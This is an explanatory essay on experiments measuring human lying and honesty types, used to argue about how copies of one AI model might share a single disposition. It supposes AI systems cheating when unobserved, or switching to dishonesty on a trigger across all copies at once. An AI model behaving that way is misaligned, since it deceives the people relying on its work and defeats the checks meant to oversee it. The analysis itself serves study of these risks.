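# What human honesty rates can tell us about an AI system that runs as many copies

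## Honesty rates in people and dispositions in copied AI systems

Behavioural economists have run hundreds of experiments in which people can cheat for money and nobody can trace the cheating to them. Some participants stay honest, some take everything they can, and many cheat but take less than they could. These results are an obvious starting point for predicting how honest AI systems will be when nobody checks their work, because developers train those systems on vast amounts of human writing. But each person exists only once, while a company can run thousands of copies of the same AI system at the same time, so an honesty rate measured across many people may not apply to the copies.

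In a hypothetical company, a thousand clerks each work alone all day with an unguarded till. Four hundred never take money, 200 always do, and the other 400 do so only in a particular circumstance, such as when they hear a rumour that the company is about to close. On a day without the rumour, 200 tills come up short, compared with 600 on a day when it reaches every clerk.

Suppose the company could replace its whole staff with a thousand copies of one clerk from the original group. If that clerk was one of the 400 who never steal, no till ever comes up short. If the clerk was one of the 200 who always steal, every till comes up short every day. If the clerk was one of the remaining 400, no till comes up short until the rumour spreads, and then every shop it reaches has a loss.

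### What an untraceable-cheating experiment measures

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges, which makes a shepherd invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man would behave no better if he had such a ring and nobody could catch him.

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) gave economists a way to test a small version of that claim. A participant rolls a die in private, reports a number, and receives money according to the report. A single report can't show that someone lied, since a person who reports a profitable number may really have rolled it. But the experimenters know how often a die lands on each number, so they can measure lying across the whole group by the excess of profitable reports.

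Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin in private and are paid if they report heads. About 500 of them will toss heads. If 700 report heads, then about 200 of the 500 who tossed tails lied, so the lying rate among people who could gain from it is about 40 percent. Because the tosses were private, nobody can tell which of the 700 lied, and about five in seven of them told the truth.

Repetition makes luck a weaker defence, because an honest person has about one chance in a million of tossing 20 heads in a row. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled data from 90 studies, in some of which each participant made many reports. In the repeated coin tosses, fewer than 1 participant in 20 always reported the winning side.

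The 400 honest clerks and 200 constant thieves are round numbers, but they are close to the results of Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, where 39 percent of participants were honest and at most 22 percent lied completely. There is less evidence for the 400 clerks who wait for a rumour. Some of the other participants in that experiment lied without making the most profitable report, but a person who always lies a little is quite different from one who is honest one day and steals the next.

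### Rates, types and dispositions

A *population rate* is the share of people, or of acts, that are dishonest in a group. You can't infer anything about any one member from it alone. Among the clerks, the rate also varies with how far the rumour spreads. If the rumour reaches a fraction *q* of the 400 who respond to it, the share of tills that come up short is 0.2 + 0.4*q*, which ranges from 20 percent when none of the 400 hear it to 60 percent when all of them do.

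A *disposition* is how likely a single agent, whether a person or an AI system, is to act in a given way in each kind of situation. For cheating, it can be written as a function *d*(*s*), the probability that the agent cheats in situation *s*. The situation includes everything the agent can observe, such as the money at stake, the instructions, the latest gossip, and whether there is a camera over the till. The disposition is the whole function *d*, including its values in situations that have never come up.

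*Types* are simple dispositions, defined here by behaviour in situations where cheating pays and nobody can trace it. An *honest type* never cheats in these situations (*d*(*s*) = 0 in all of them). An *exploitative type* always cheats, and as much as it can (*d*(*s*) = 1 in all of them). A *conditional type* is honest in some and cheats in others, and the *trigger* is the circumstance that switches it from honest to dishonest, which for the clerks is the rumour. Real people fit these types only roughly. A probability of cheating also leaves out the amount, which matters because some people seem to cheat by less than they could. In nearly all the die-roll experiments that Abeler and colleagues collected, participants reported the second-best number more often than the one time in six that honest rolls would produce.

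Different dispositions can produce the same population rate. Suppose 200 tills in a thousand come up short today. The company may employ 200 constant thieves and 800 honest clerks, or a thousand clerks who each steal at random one day in five. Or all thousand may be clerks who would steal if they heard a certain rumour, and 200 heard it this morning. The day's count would be the same in all three cases, but if the rumour spread, the third company could lose money at every till tomorrow, while the first would still have 800 honest clerks.

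Some theoretical work does treat a type as one number. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds on an evolutionary model in which each individual takes one action with probability *f* and the alternative otherwise, and *f* defines the type. This makes questions about reproduction tractable, but the model cannot represent a trigger that changes an individual's behavior.

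### Models, weights and copies

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines *weights* as the parameters that represent the strength of these connections. Training sets the weights. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of various connections so that the network does better (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers do not write the resulting behaviour as rules.

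A *model* is one trained AI system, fixed by its weights, though usage varies a good deal. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of "AI model" were sparse and often derivative. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the plan of the network), and a system as the model together with its interface and other components.

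The boundary between a model and the system around it can affect who is held legally responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because components outside the model had drawn out the behaviour. In the notation above, those components are part of *s*, and they can change what a model does without changing its weights.

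A *copy* is one running instance of a model, with its own task, inputs and random choices but the same weights. The numbers can be large. Lo and Zhao cite a report by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. (An AI agent, in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is an AI that can plan and carry out tasks of several steps with little or no human oversight.)

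Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024), says that every server running a copy of its model Claude loads the same model file, which never changes, and runs the same software. Two new human clerks with the same schooling and the same handbook have nothing like this in common.

Copies still differ in their tasks, their inputs and the random choices made as they write. One copy may be reconciling invoices while another answers complaints, and each reads its own documents and messages. The randomness arises because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies that read the same text can therefore write different things.

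Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the household has one agent or eighteen. They are concerned with legal liability, but their account of six sources of an AI agent's goals is also useful for thinking about honesty. Every copy inherits the training data, the rewards for behaving as the developer wishes, and the rewards for solving problems with checkable answers. The system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), the user's request and the environment can vary between copies.

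So one copy of the conditional clerk may steal while another, on the same afternoon, does not, because the rumour has reached only one of their shops. The copies have the same *d* but a different *s*. Arbel and colleagues point out that whoever makes a copy chooses how much to copy: the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. The more that is copied, the more of *s* the copies share at the start.

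### The optimistic argument and the reply from copying

With these terms in hand, a hopeful line of reasoning about AI is easy to state:

1. Many people stay honest even when nobody can trace their cheating.
2. An AI system that learned from human conduct resembles people in this respect.
3. So AI systems will be about as honest as people.
4. Societies cope with the level of dishonesty that people show.

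If all of this is right, societies will cope with the dishonesty of AI systems too.

A large body of data supports Premise 1. Abeler and colleagues report that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and that raising the possible gain from a few cents to 50 dollars made no difference. The experiments did not test whether the pattern holds for sums that would change someone's life.

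Premise 2 rests on how training works. Developers first train a model on human writing, then reward some of its responses and penalise others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a network that can produce new poems in the style of 19th-century romantic poetry after processing enough of it. A model might likewise learn honest dealing from enough examples of people dealing honestly. Arbel and colleagues compare the result of the later rewards and penalties to a puppy whose owner scolds it for accidents in the living room, and which may conclude that accidents in the bedroom are allowed. This later training could leave a model more or less honest than the people it learned from.

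Premise 4 seems safe to assume for the company with a thousand human clerks. The company loses money at 200 tills on a quiet day, but it knows roughly what to expect and can raise its prices to cover the loss or pay for auditors.

The reply from copying is an objection to the step from premise 3 to 4, and it is compatible with premises 1 and 2. Societies have learned to live with dishonesty in which some clerks steal and most of their colleagues do not. If we draw one clerk at random from the thousand and copy that clerk, the share of each type becomes the chance that all the copies are of that type. There is a 40 percent chance that all thousand copies are honest types, a 20 percent chance that all are exploitative types, and a 40 percent chance that all are conditional types with the same trigger. Premise 3 could be true in the sense that the average over many such draws matches the human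 rate, but the company would still never see a day with 200 short tills unless the rumour happened to reach exactly 200 of its conditional copies.

Concern about shared failure extends beyond honesty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the outputs of parallel instances may not be independent, and that one common weakness may affect many applications. It adds that local safeguards affect the consequences. In the company's case, a lock on the till would limit the loss no matter which clerk was working.

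The reply relies on two assumptions that the clerk example makes look more natural than they are. Developers choose what to reward and can test a model before they release it, but the reply treats training as a random draw from the human range. It also assumes that the resulting clerk has a clear-cut disposition. If training instead produced a clerk who steals at random one day in five, and each of a thousand copies made its own random choices, about 200 tills would be short on a typical day, much as with the original staff when there was no rumour.

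Copying also multiplies honesty. On a quiet day, the draw gives the company a four-in-five chance that no till comes up short. That never happens with the thousand human clerks, because 200 of them always steal. Lo and Zhao find a different benefit in a mathematical model. In the model, AI instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can fail together. They then depend largely on people to restore them. If people prefer to restore the systems that have served them well, helpful behaviour works as insurance against shared failure, and natural selection among AI systems can favour it. The benefit disappears in the model if people are too poor at telling which systems served them well, or once the systems can restore themselves well enough without help.

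## How experiments sort people into honest, exploitative and conditional types

The clerk company's mix of types resembles the result of an experiment in which nobody observed individual lies. Simple arithmetic converts the anonymous reports into shares of each type, but it depends on assumptions about how liars behave. Later researchers have found ways to observe individuals more closely, and the shares they find are often quite different.

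### Deriving types from a single die roll

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran their task with students in Zurich, at the end of other experiments. Each student rolled a die with no experimenter in the room and reported the number. Students received that many Swiss francs (worth about 80 US cents each), except that a 6 paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions encouraged students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing didn't reveal the first roll.

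If everyone had been honest, each payoff would have made up about 16.7 percent of the 389 reports from first-time participants. Participants reported 4 and 5 francs much more often than that. The last three rows of the table divide these reports among the types, as rounded percentages of all participants.

| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if all are honest | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
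| Observed | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| From honest types | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| From full liars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| From everyone else | 0 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 6.6 |

The sorting starts with the people who reported rolling a 6, which paid nothing. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so presumably they had all really rolled one. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the 6.4 percent who reported it should be about a sixth of all the honest people. The other five-sixths rolled a number that paid more and reported it truthfully. Multiplying 6.4 percent by six gives an honest share of about 39 percent.

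This multiplication assumes that the die is fair and that nobody reports a 6 after rolling something else. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call 39 percent an upper limit because the second assumption could fail, for example if someone claims a lower payoff to look honest. The multiplication also assumes that people who admit the worst roll would have admitted any other, which seems reasonable because the temptation to lie is strongest after a 6.

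A full liar reports 5 francs whatever the roll. Reports of 5 made up 35.0 percent of the total, 18.3 percentage points more than the 16.7 percent expected if everyone were honest. This excess leaves out the one in six full liars who rolled a 5 and could report it truthfully. Multiplying by 6/5 includes them and gives 22 percent. This figure is also an upper limit, provided that nobody who rolled a 5 reported less, because some of the excess may come from people who would falsely report 5 after some rolls but not others.

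That leaves at least 39 percent for everyone else. According to the paper's introduction, "another 20%" lied partially, which would leave about a fifth of the participants unaccounted for. The 20 percent may refer only to people who falsely reported a 4, since they make up about 21 percent of participants once the honest reports of 4 are subtracted.

Multiplying by six also magnifies the effect of chance. Only 25 students reported a payoff of zero, and the usual formula for sampling error puts the honest share between about 24 and 53 percent. In one set of sessions, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the payoffs for half of the participants. Two of the 79 students on ordinary pay reported zero, compared with nine of the 80 on triple pay. Multiplying by six gives honest shares of 15 and 68 percent, but a test comparing all the reports in the two groups found no clear difference (p = 0.10),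 so the gap is not good evidence that higher pay made students honest.

Two methods can also give different estimates of the honest share for the same people. Among 111 students who took part a second time, the zero-payoff formula gives 27 percent. The other method starts with the 25 students who reported 0 to 3 francs on their second visit. Their first-visit reports were spread almost evenly over the six payoffs, as honest reports would be. Honest people get a payoff of 0 to 3 francs two-thirds of the time, so if all 25 were honest, the group had about 37 honest students, or a third of the total.

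Some people who claim less than the maximum may do so for reasons other than reluctance to lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 other students choose a payment between 0 and 5 francs without rolling a die, so the students had nothing to lie about. Five of them took less than 5 francs.

Still, a simple dislike of big lies does not easily explain why so many students reported 4 francs. A student willing to overstate by at most one franc would turn a 3 into a 4, but would also turn a 4 into a 5, so reports of 4 would still come from only one roll in six. A student who lies only for a large gain would report 5. For 4 to come up more than a sixth of the time, some people must choose it when they could as easily claim 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these people want to disguise the lie. When the researchers asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, 25 did not expect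 an excess of 4s, so they would not have found a report of 4 suspicious.

### How much one person's reports reveal

If each participant makes many reports, researchers can score each participant's dishonesty. *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games* (Harmon, 2021) works out what such a score means and how reliable it is.

For a game with two outcomes, such as a coin toss, Harmon defines a person's cheat rate as the probability that they report a win when they have actually lost. This is *d*(*s*) for a single situation, a losing round of that game. If *p* is the true chance of winning and *w* is the share of rounds in which the person reports a win, the estimated cheat rate is (*w* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Someone who reports seven wins in ten coin tosses has an estimated rate of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, as if they had lied on 40 percent of their losing tosses. But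 an honest person has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven wins in ten.

Harmon attributes the error in the score to luck in the tosses and chance variation in conduct. Someone who cheats half the time on average may cheat in more or less than half of the losing rounds of a single game. The estimate is right on average, so a group's mean score is informative even when each person plays once.

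Scoring individuals takes many more rounds. For an honest person tossing a fair coin *K* times, the standard deviation of the score is 1/√*K*, which is 1 for a single toss, about 0.32 for ten and 0.1 for a hundred. A single toss can only give a score of +1 or −1, even though nobody's true cheat rate is below 0.

The noise matters most when researchers use the scores to predict something else, such as misconduct at school, because it makes the link look weaker than it is. If *V* is the variance of true cheat rates and *E* is the variance of the error, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by *V*/(*V* + *E*). Suppose half of a population never cheats at the coin toss and the other half always does, so *V* is 0.25. With one toss each, *E* is 0.5 and the estimated effect is only a third of the true one. With ten tosses each, it is five-sixths.

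Harmon addresses this problem by computing two scores for each person from separate rounds and using one as an instrument for the other. Luck in one set of rounds is unrelated to luck in the other, so any correlation between the two scores reflects real differences between people. This works only if each person plays at least two rounds and cheating in one set does not affect cheating in the other.

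Even over many rounds, different patterns of lying can produce the same reports. Harmon shows this with two imaginary die-rollers who are paid more for reporting higher numbers. One adds 1 to every roll below 6. The other tells the truth except after rolling a 1, when he reports a 6. The adder lies five times as often, but both report each number from 2 to 5 a sixth of the time and 6 a third of the time, so collecting more reports can't distinguish them. A coin-toss game avoids this problem because there is only one way to lie, but it can't measure how large a lie someone tells.

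Repeated coin tosses suggest that full liars are much rarer than the Zurich estimate of 22 percent. In the experiments collected by Abeler and colleagues, fewer than 1 participant in 20 always claimed the winning side. Most were honest or claimed slightly more wins than they had. Average reports did not change with the number of rounds, so repetition doesn't seem to make people more honest overall.

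However, a long series of reported wins is more suspicious than a single one, so someone who would lie to get the full payout on a single roll might report a few losses to avoid looking like a cheat. Counting only the people who always claim to win would then miss this exploitative type.

### Recording the true outcome

In *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues built a website that tosses a virtual coin and logs the result, which participants believed was private. Participants used it on their own phones and were free to choose a similar site instead. They received 1 dollar for taking part and 5 more if they reported white. The 178 people in the final sample were 93 university students in a laboratory and 85 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

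Somewhat under half of each group tossed white on the first try and had no reason to cheat. The rest divided as follows.

| What the participant did | Laboratory (52 people) | Online (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed black and reported black | 41% | 37% |
| Tossed black, kept tossing until white, reported white | 17% | 7% |
| Tossed black and reported white | 23% | 7% |
| Never tossed and reported white | 19% | 49% |

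In an ordinary coin-toss experiment, the last three rows would look identical, because everyone in them reports white. People who kept tossing broke the one-toss rule, but they did eventually see a white coin. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suggest that breaking an instruction damages people's self-image less than lying for money. The people who never tossed reported white without that justification.

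The shares depend on whom the researchers counted. They excluded 28 people who took more than five seconds to answer and did not visit the website, since these people may have used a different one. They classified people who answered faster without visiting it as never having tossed. Removing the lucky participants also makes honesty look rarer than it was, because it removes about half of the people who tossed but none of those who never tossed. Half of the people who never tossed would also have got white if they had tossed. Counting only half of them raises the honest share to about 45 percent in the laboratory and 49 percent online.

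Pascual-Ezama and colleagues repeated the experiment with a virtual die and 172 new participants, using the Zurich payoffs in dollars. Among those who did not roll a 5, 64 percent of the laboratory group and 57 percent of the online group followed the rules and told the truth. The researchers think honesty may cost less with a die, since a person who admits to rolling a 4 gives up only 1 dollar, compared with 5 dollars for admitting to a black toss.

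This makes the 64 percent hard to compare with the 39 percent from Zurich. Most of the people whom Pascual-Ezama and colleagues counted as honest had rolled a number from 1 to 4, and some of them might have lied if they had rolled a 6. Participants were more likely to cheat after a 6, especially online. The Zurich formula uses only people who admitted a 6, so it comes closer to counting honest types, while the 64 percent is the share of people who behaved honestly on one occasion.

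Researchers can also have people state what they would do after every possible outcome. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013), in *Measuring lying aversion*, paired 36 senders with 36 receivers in Munich. A computer assigned each pair a number from 1 to 6, which only the sender could see, and the sender reported a number to the receiver. The sender earned 10 points plus twice the reported number. A receiver who relied on the report earned 10 points if it was true and nothing if it was false, and could earn 3 points by ignoring it. In each of 24 periods, senders chose a report for each of the six possible numbers before learning the actual one.

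Each plan shows what the sender would report for six possible numbers instead of one. Of the plans submitted, 33 percent were completely truthful and 28 percent were to report 6 whatever the number. In another 23 percent, senders told the truth about high numbers and exaggerated low ones. These senders are conditional types in the strict sense, because whether they lie depends on how much they gain from it. In the remaining plans, senders either lied about every number or followed no clear pattern.

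Counting people gives a very different result from counting plans. Only 5 of the 36 senders (14 percent) were truthful in all 24 periods, and another 5 always reported 6. Many of the rest were still trying out different plans in the early periods. In the last six periods, 19 percent were always truthful, 22 percent always reported 6, and 8 percent kept to a plan that depended on the gain. The task differs from a private die roll in more than the number of decisions, because the experimenters could see every lie and a lie could hurt another participant.

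### Two fixed types or graded costs

Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, proposed that two types may be enough to describe people: those who never lie, and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying to the outcome of telling the truth.

In an earlier experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy, the share of people who lied changed with how much the liar stood to gain and how much the other person stood to lose. Hurkens and Kartik pointed out that these changes need not reflect a varying reluctance to lie. Someone with no objection to lying may still care about the other person, and so may prefer the truthful outcome when a lie would do too much harm. Hurkens and Kartik showed that two fixed types of people could account for Gneezy's data. They could not reject this hypothesis in similar experiments of their own, although this is weaker than confirming it.

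In *Preferences for Truthfulness*, Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) removed the other person from the experiment. They asked 261 students at the University of Zurich to act as the head of a company that had earned 31 cents per share. The students could announce either 31 cents or 35 cents, which was false but legal in the story. The market was a computer program that accepted either announcement. Each student made this choice five times. Announcing 35 cents always paid 1.50 francs, while the payment for the truth varied from 1.50 down to 0.30 francs.

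When a lie has no victim, people who don't object to lying should lie whenever it pays more. Under the two-type hypothesis, the share of people who tell the truth should therefore be the same at every positive price of honesty. Instead, that share fell from 52 percent when the truth cost 0.30 francs to 31 percent at 0.60, 23 percent at 0.90 and 21 percent at 1.20. When the truth cost nothing, 82 percent told it.

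If no student became more honest as honesty became more expensive, these figures can be read as shares of types. About 21 percent told the truth at every price, 48 percent lied at every positive price, and 31 percent told the truth at lower prices but lied at higher ones. The truthful share barely changed between the two highest prices, which fits a core of people who would not lie for any sum on offer. Those sums were tiny, though, so the experiment can't show how many of these people would lie for more money.

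Gibson and colleagues also measured how far each student treated truthfulness as a protected value, meaning one they would not trade for other things. Each additional point on a scale from 0 to 6 was associated with a 17 percent higher probability of telling the truth. Price mattered less to students with high scores, but in the fitted model it affected even those with the maximum score.

So the strict two-type hypothesis looks wrong, at least for small sums. It is less clear what should replace it. One possibility is that people mind larger lies more, and each person lies up to the point where the money no longer makes up for it. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) developed a model of aversion to lying and tested it by having people report a randomly drawn number. The most common lie was the maximum, but some people told smaller ones. Partial lies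 were more common when the experimenter could not see the true number. This fits the idea that some people tell smaller lies to look honest, since that cannot work if the experimenter has seen the number. It also suggests that people care about more than the size of the lie.

Duch, Laroze and Zakharov (2018), in *Once a liar always a liar?*, tested whether reluctance to lie grows with the size of the lie by varying the reward for each unit of lying. They recruited 1,080 people in Britain, Russia and Chile. In each of ten periods, participants earned money by adding two-digit numbers and then declared their earnings. The experimenters deducted a fixed percentage of the declared amount, 10 to 30 percent in most sessions, and shared it among the participant's group of four. Participants could declare any amount from zero to their full earnings, and the experimenters knew what each had earned.

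If people's aversion to lying rises smoothly with the size of the lie, a higher deduction should lead some honest people to hide a little and partial liars to hide more, with some partial liars hiding everything. Duch and colleagues found no consistent shift of this kind, although a few comparisons between deduction rates were statistically significant.

Most participants kept to one kind of behaviour. In at least eight of the ten periods, 35 percent declared none of their earnings, 24 percent declared part, and 20 percent declared all. The remaining 22 percent were less consistent. Duch and colleagues conclude that some people mind lying very little, while partial liars lie up to a personal limit that barely changes with the amount of money at stake. Partial liars may still think well of themselves after a small lie and feel discomfort only beyond that limit.

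Other differences support treating maximal and partial lying as separate phenomena. People who were good at the adding task were more likely to hide everything, and less likely to hide a part or be honest. The same was true of people who had given nothing in an earlier task where they could share money with a stranger. Decisions to lie in part also took longer than honest declarations or maximal lies. One would expect decision times to fall between the two if partial lying were just a milder form of maximal lying.

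Gibson and colleagues found a strong response to money and Duch and colleagues found almost none, but their experiments had different designs. Each of Gibson's students saw all five prices, which may have encouraged them to compare prices and vary their answers. Duch and colleagues changed the deduction rate between sessions, so nobody faced two rates in the same ten periods. Gibson's students also had only one lie available, so someone willing to claim 33 cents but no more had to choose between the truth and a lie beyond that limit.

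The hypothesis of two fixed types describes many people fairly well. In the experiment by Duch and colleagues, just over half of the participants were either consistently honest or consistently lied as much as they could. But the hypothesis doesn't account for the quarter who consistently hid part of their earnings, or for the students in Gibson's experiment who switched between honesty and lying depending on how much money honesty cost them.

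### How far the shares move with the method

The table compares the classifications, in percent. It leaves out the virtual coin, which did not allow partial lying. The row for Gibson and colleagues assumes that no student became more honest as the price rose. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Study and basis of classification | Honest | Cheat to the full | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
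| Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi: one die roll, inferred from the group | 39 | 22 | 39 |
| Pascual-Ezama and colleagues: one virtual die roll, laboratory | 64 | 22 | 15 |
| Pascual-Ezama and colleagues: one virtual die roll, online | 57 | 18 | 26 |
| Gibson and colleagues: choices at four positive prices | 21 | 48 | 31 |
| Gneezy and colleagues: senders' plans | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Gneezy and colleagues: senders over 24 periods | 14 | 14 | 72 |
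| Duch and colleagues: at least 8 periods out of 10 | 20 | 35 | 46 |

In every row, some people are honest at a cost to themselves, some take all they can, and a substantial group does neither. The researchers disagree about why the people in the last column behave as they do.

The numbers are much less settled, with the honest share ranging from 14 to 64 percent and the share who cheat fully from 14 to 48 percent. This is partly because some tests are harder to pass. A participant who rolls once can look honest by being lucky, whereas a sender in Munich had to give six truthful answers in each of 24 periods. The definition of full cheating also varies. Gibson's students could tell only one lie, so anyone willing to tell it counts as cheating fully.

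The proportions of each type also depend on the sample, even when the method stays the same. Duch and colleagues found that 52 percent of their British participants were consistent maximal liars, compared with 28 percent in Russia and 12 percent in Chile. Consistently honest participants made up 14, 7 and 39 percent, respectively. If the company picked the one clerk to copy from people like these, it would be more than four times as likely to pick a constant thief from the British group as from the Chilean one.

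The last column is also not a count of conditional types, because a single die roll shows each person in only one situation and can't reveal whether they would behave differently in another. The plans in Munich and the price list in Zurich do show people switching between honesty and lying, but the researchers varied only the money at stake. The clerks who steal after hearing a rumour would have counted as honest in all of these experiments, because no experiment included the rumour.

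## Whether a person's honesty is stable, and what conditional honesty depends on

Most experiments that sort people into types last no longer than an afternoon, but an employer who calls a clerk honest and leaves them alone with the till expects the clerk to stay honest. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether labels like "honest" describe lasting traits, and their first test case was dishonesty.

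### Deceit among schoolchildren

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first part of a large study of children's character. According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, more than 10,000 schoolchildren took part. Hartshorne and May gave them chances to cheat, steal and lie with no apparent risk of being caught, and secretly recorded what each child did. They tested each kind of deceit in several ways. For example, a child might have a chance to steal money at a party, during a game or in the classroom.

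Hartshorne and May concluded that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation. The correlations between tests ranged from −0.003 to 0.312, where 0 means one test doesn't help predict another and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. If honesty were a general trait, the correlations should have been higher, because the children who cheated on one test would also have been the ones who stole or lied on another.

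Most people expect honesty to be much more consistent than this. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, cites a study that asked people how likely the more honest of two individuals in one situation was to be the more honest in the next. They typically said about 80 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. The measured correlation was 0.23, which corresponds to a probability of less than 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

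The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that the low correlations did not show that individual children were inconsistent. Hartshorne and May had decided that lying and stealing belonged together, but the children may not have seen the two as related. Krahe gives the example of a child who lies to escape punishment but never steals from classmates, because she has plenty of pocket money. She may behave like this every time, yet Hartshorne and May, judging by the correlation, would still count her as inconsistent.

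In the company example, 20 percent of the clerks steal on a quiet day and 60 percent steal on a day when the rumour reaches everyone. Each clerk follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knew the rules could predict every theft. Yet the correlation between stealing on the two days is only about 0.41 ((0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6)/√(0.16 × 0.24)), because the rumour changes what 400 of the 1,000 clerks do.

### Averages and single acts

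The argument became fiercest after 1968, when the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on many aspects of personality and found little evidence of consistency except in some areas of intellectual functioning. The view that conduct depends more on circumstances than on character became known as situationism.

Doris brought the argument into moral philosophy. One of his examples is a 1972 experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people who had just made a call from a phone booth in a shopping plaza. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime in the coin return slot, 14 helped her, compared with only 1 of the 25 who had found nothing. The groups were small, and the experiment tested helping rather than honesty, but it is hard to think of a character trait that would explain the difference.

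Doris accepts that people differ, but proposes that their traits are "local", or tied to narrow kinds of situation. For example, someone may reliably help after finding a dime and reliably walk past otherwise. He doubts that many people have broad traits such as honesty, which would have to hold up under pressure and in unfamiliar circumstances. Defenders of virtue can reply that truly honest people are rare, so we can learn little about them from studies of ordinary people. Doris takes this reply seriously, but thinks that accepting it means giving up much of what makes an ethics of character attractive.

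The psychologist Seymour Epstein answered situationism differently, arguing that a single act is a poor measure of a person. Suppose the correlation between people's conduct in any two situations is *r*. If researchers average each person's conduct over *k* situations, and then over another *k*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between the two averages as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.23, averaging over 10 situations raises the correlation to 0.75, and averaging over 50 raises it to 0.94.

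So people's averages can differ widely and lastingly even when single acts correlate weakly. But averaging helps much less in predicting what someone will do next. Under the same assumptions, a person's average over 10 past situations correlates at 0.42 with their conduct in one new situation, and a longer record cannot raise this above √0.23, or 0.48. Doris quotes Epstein's own admission that predicting particular behaviours in particular situations is "usually hopeless".

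*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of the debate are right, because traits predict a person's typical conduct over long periods well but conduct at a given moment badly. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. Knowing clerks' traits would help an employer predict which of them will steal most over a year, but not what one of them will do on a particular day.

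### Stable patterns of "if" and "then"

Averaging a person's behavior treats its variation across situations as noise. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that much of this variation is part of the personality itself. They compare an average to a region's climate, which shows that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but does not explain or predict changes in the weather. In their view, a person has a stable pattern of responses of the form "if A happens, she does X, but if B happens, she does Y".

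Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded how children responded to five events: teasing by another child, a friendly approach by another child, praise from an adult, a warning from an adult, and a "time out" as punishment. The researchers then compared each child's behavior in each event with the norm for that event. This removed the general tendency to be more aggressive when teased than when praised, leaving only what was distinctive about each child.

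Child 9 was much more verbally aggressive than other children after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with others, when another child was friendly. To see whether such patterns lasted, the researchers divided the observations of each child into two sets and correlated the child's pattern in one set with the pattern in the other. If the differences between situations had been noise, these correlations would have averaged zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk.

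These figures are moderate at best, and none concerns honesty, but they show that some of the variation that an average discards is stable. Patterns like these may also be what people have in mind when they call themselves consistent. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of how conscientiously 63 college students behaved in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent from one situation to another than the other students. However, their if-then profiles had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none.

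*Music As a Sacred Cue?* reports an experiment in which participants in Mauritius, the United States and the Czech Republic could cheat by overstating how many number puzzles they had solved. Some heard religious music, some heard secular music and a control group heard neither. The type of music made no significant difference to the average amount of cheating. But among those who heard religious music, the more religious participants cheated less, while religiosity made no significant difference in the other two groups.

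The pattern appears only if researchers record the features of a situation that matter to the people in it. The camp study took its five events from how children and staff described one another, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". If someone logged the clerks' thefts only by day of the week, the 400 conditional clerks would look erratic. Adding the rumours to the log would show that their behaviour was perfectly regular.

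### From one task or week to the next

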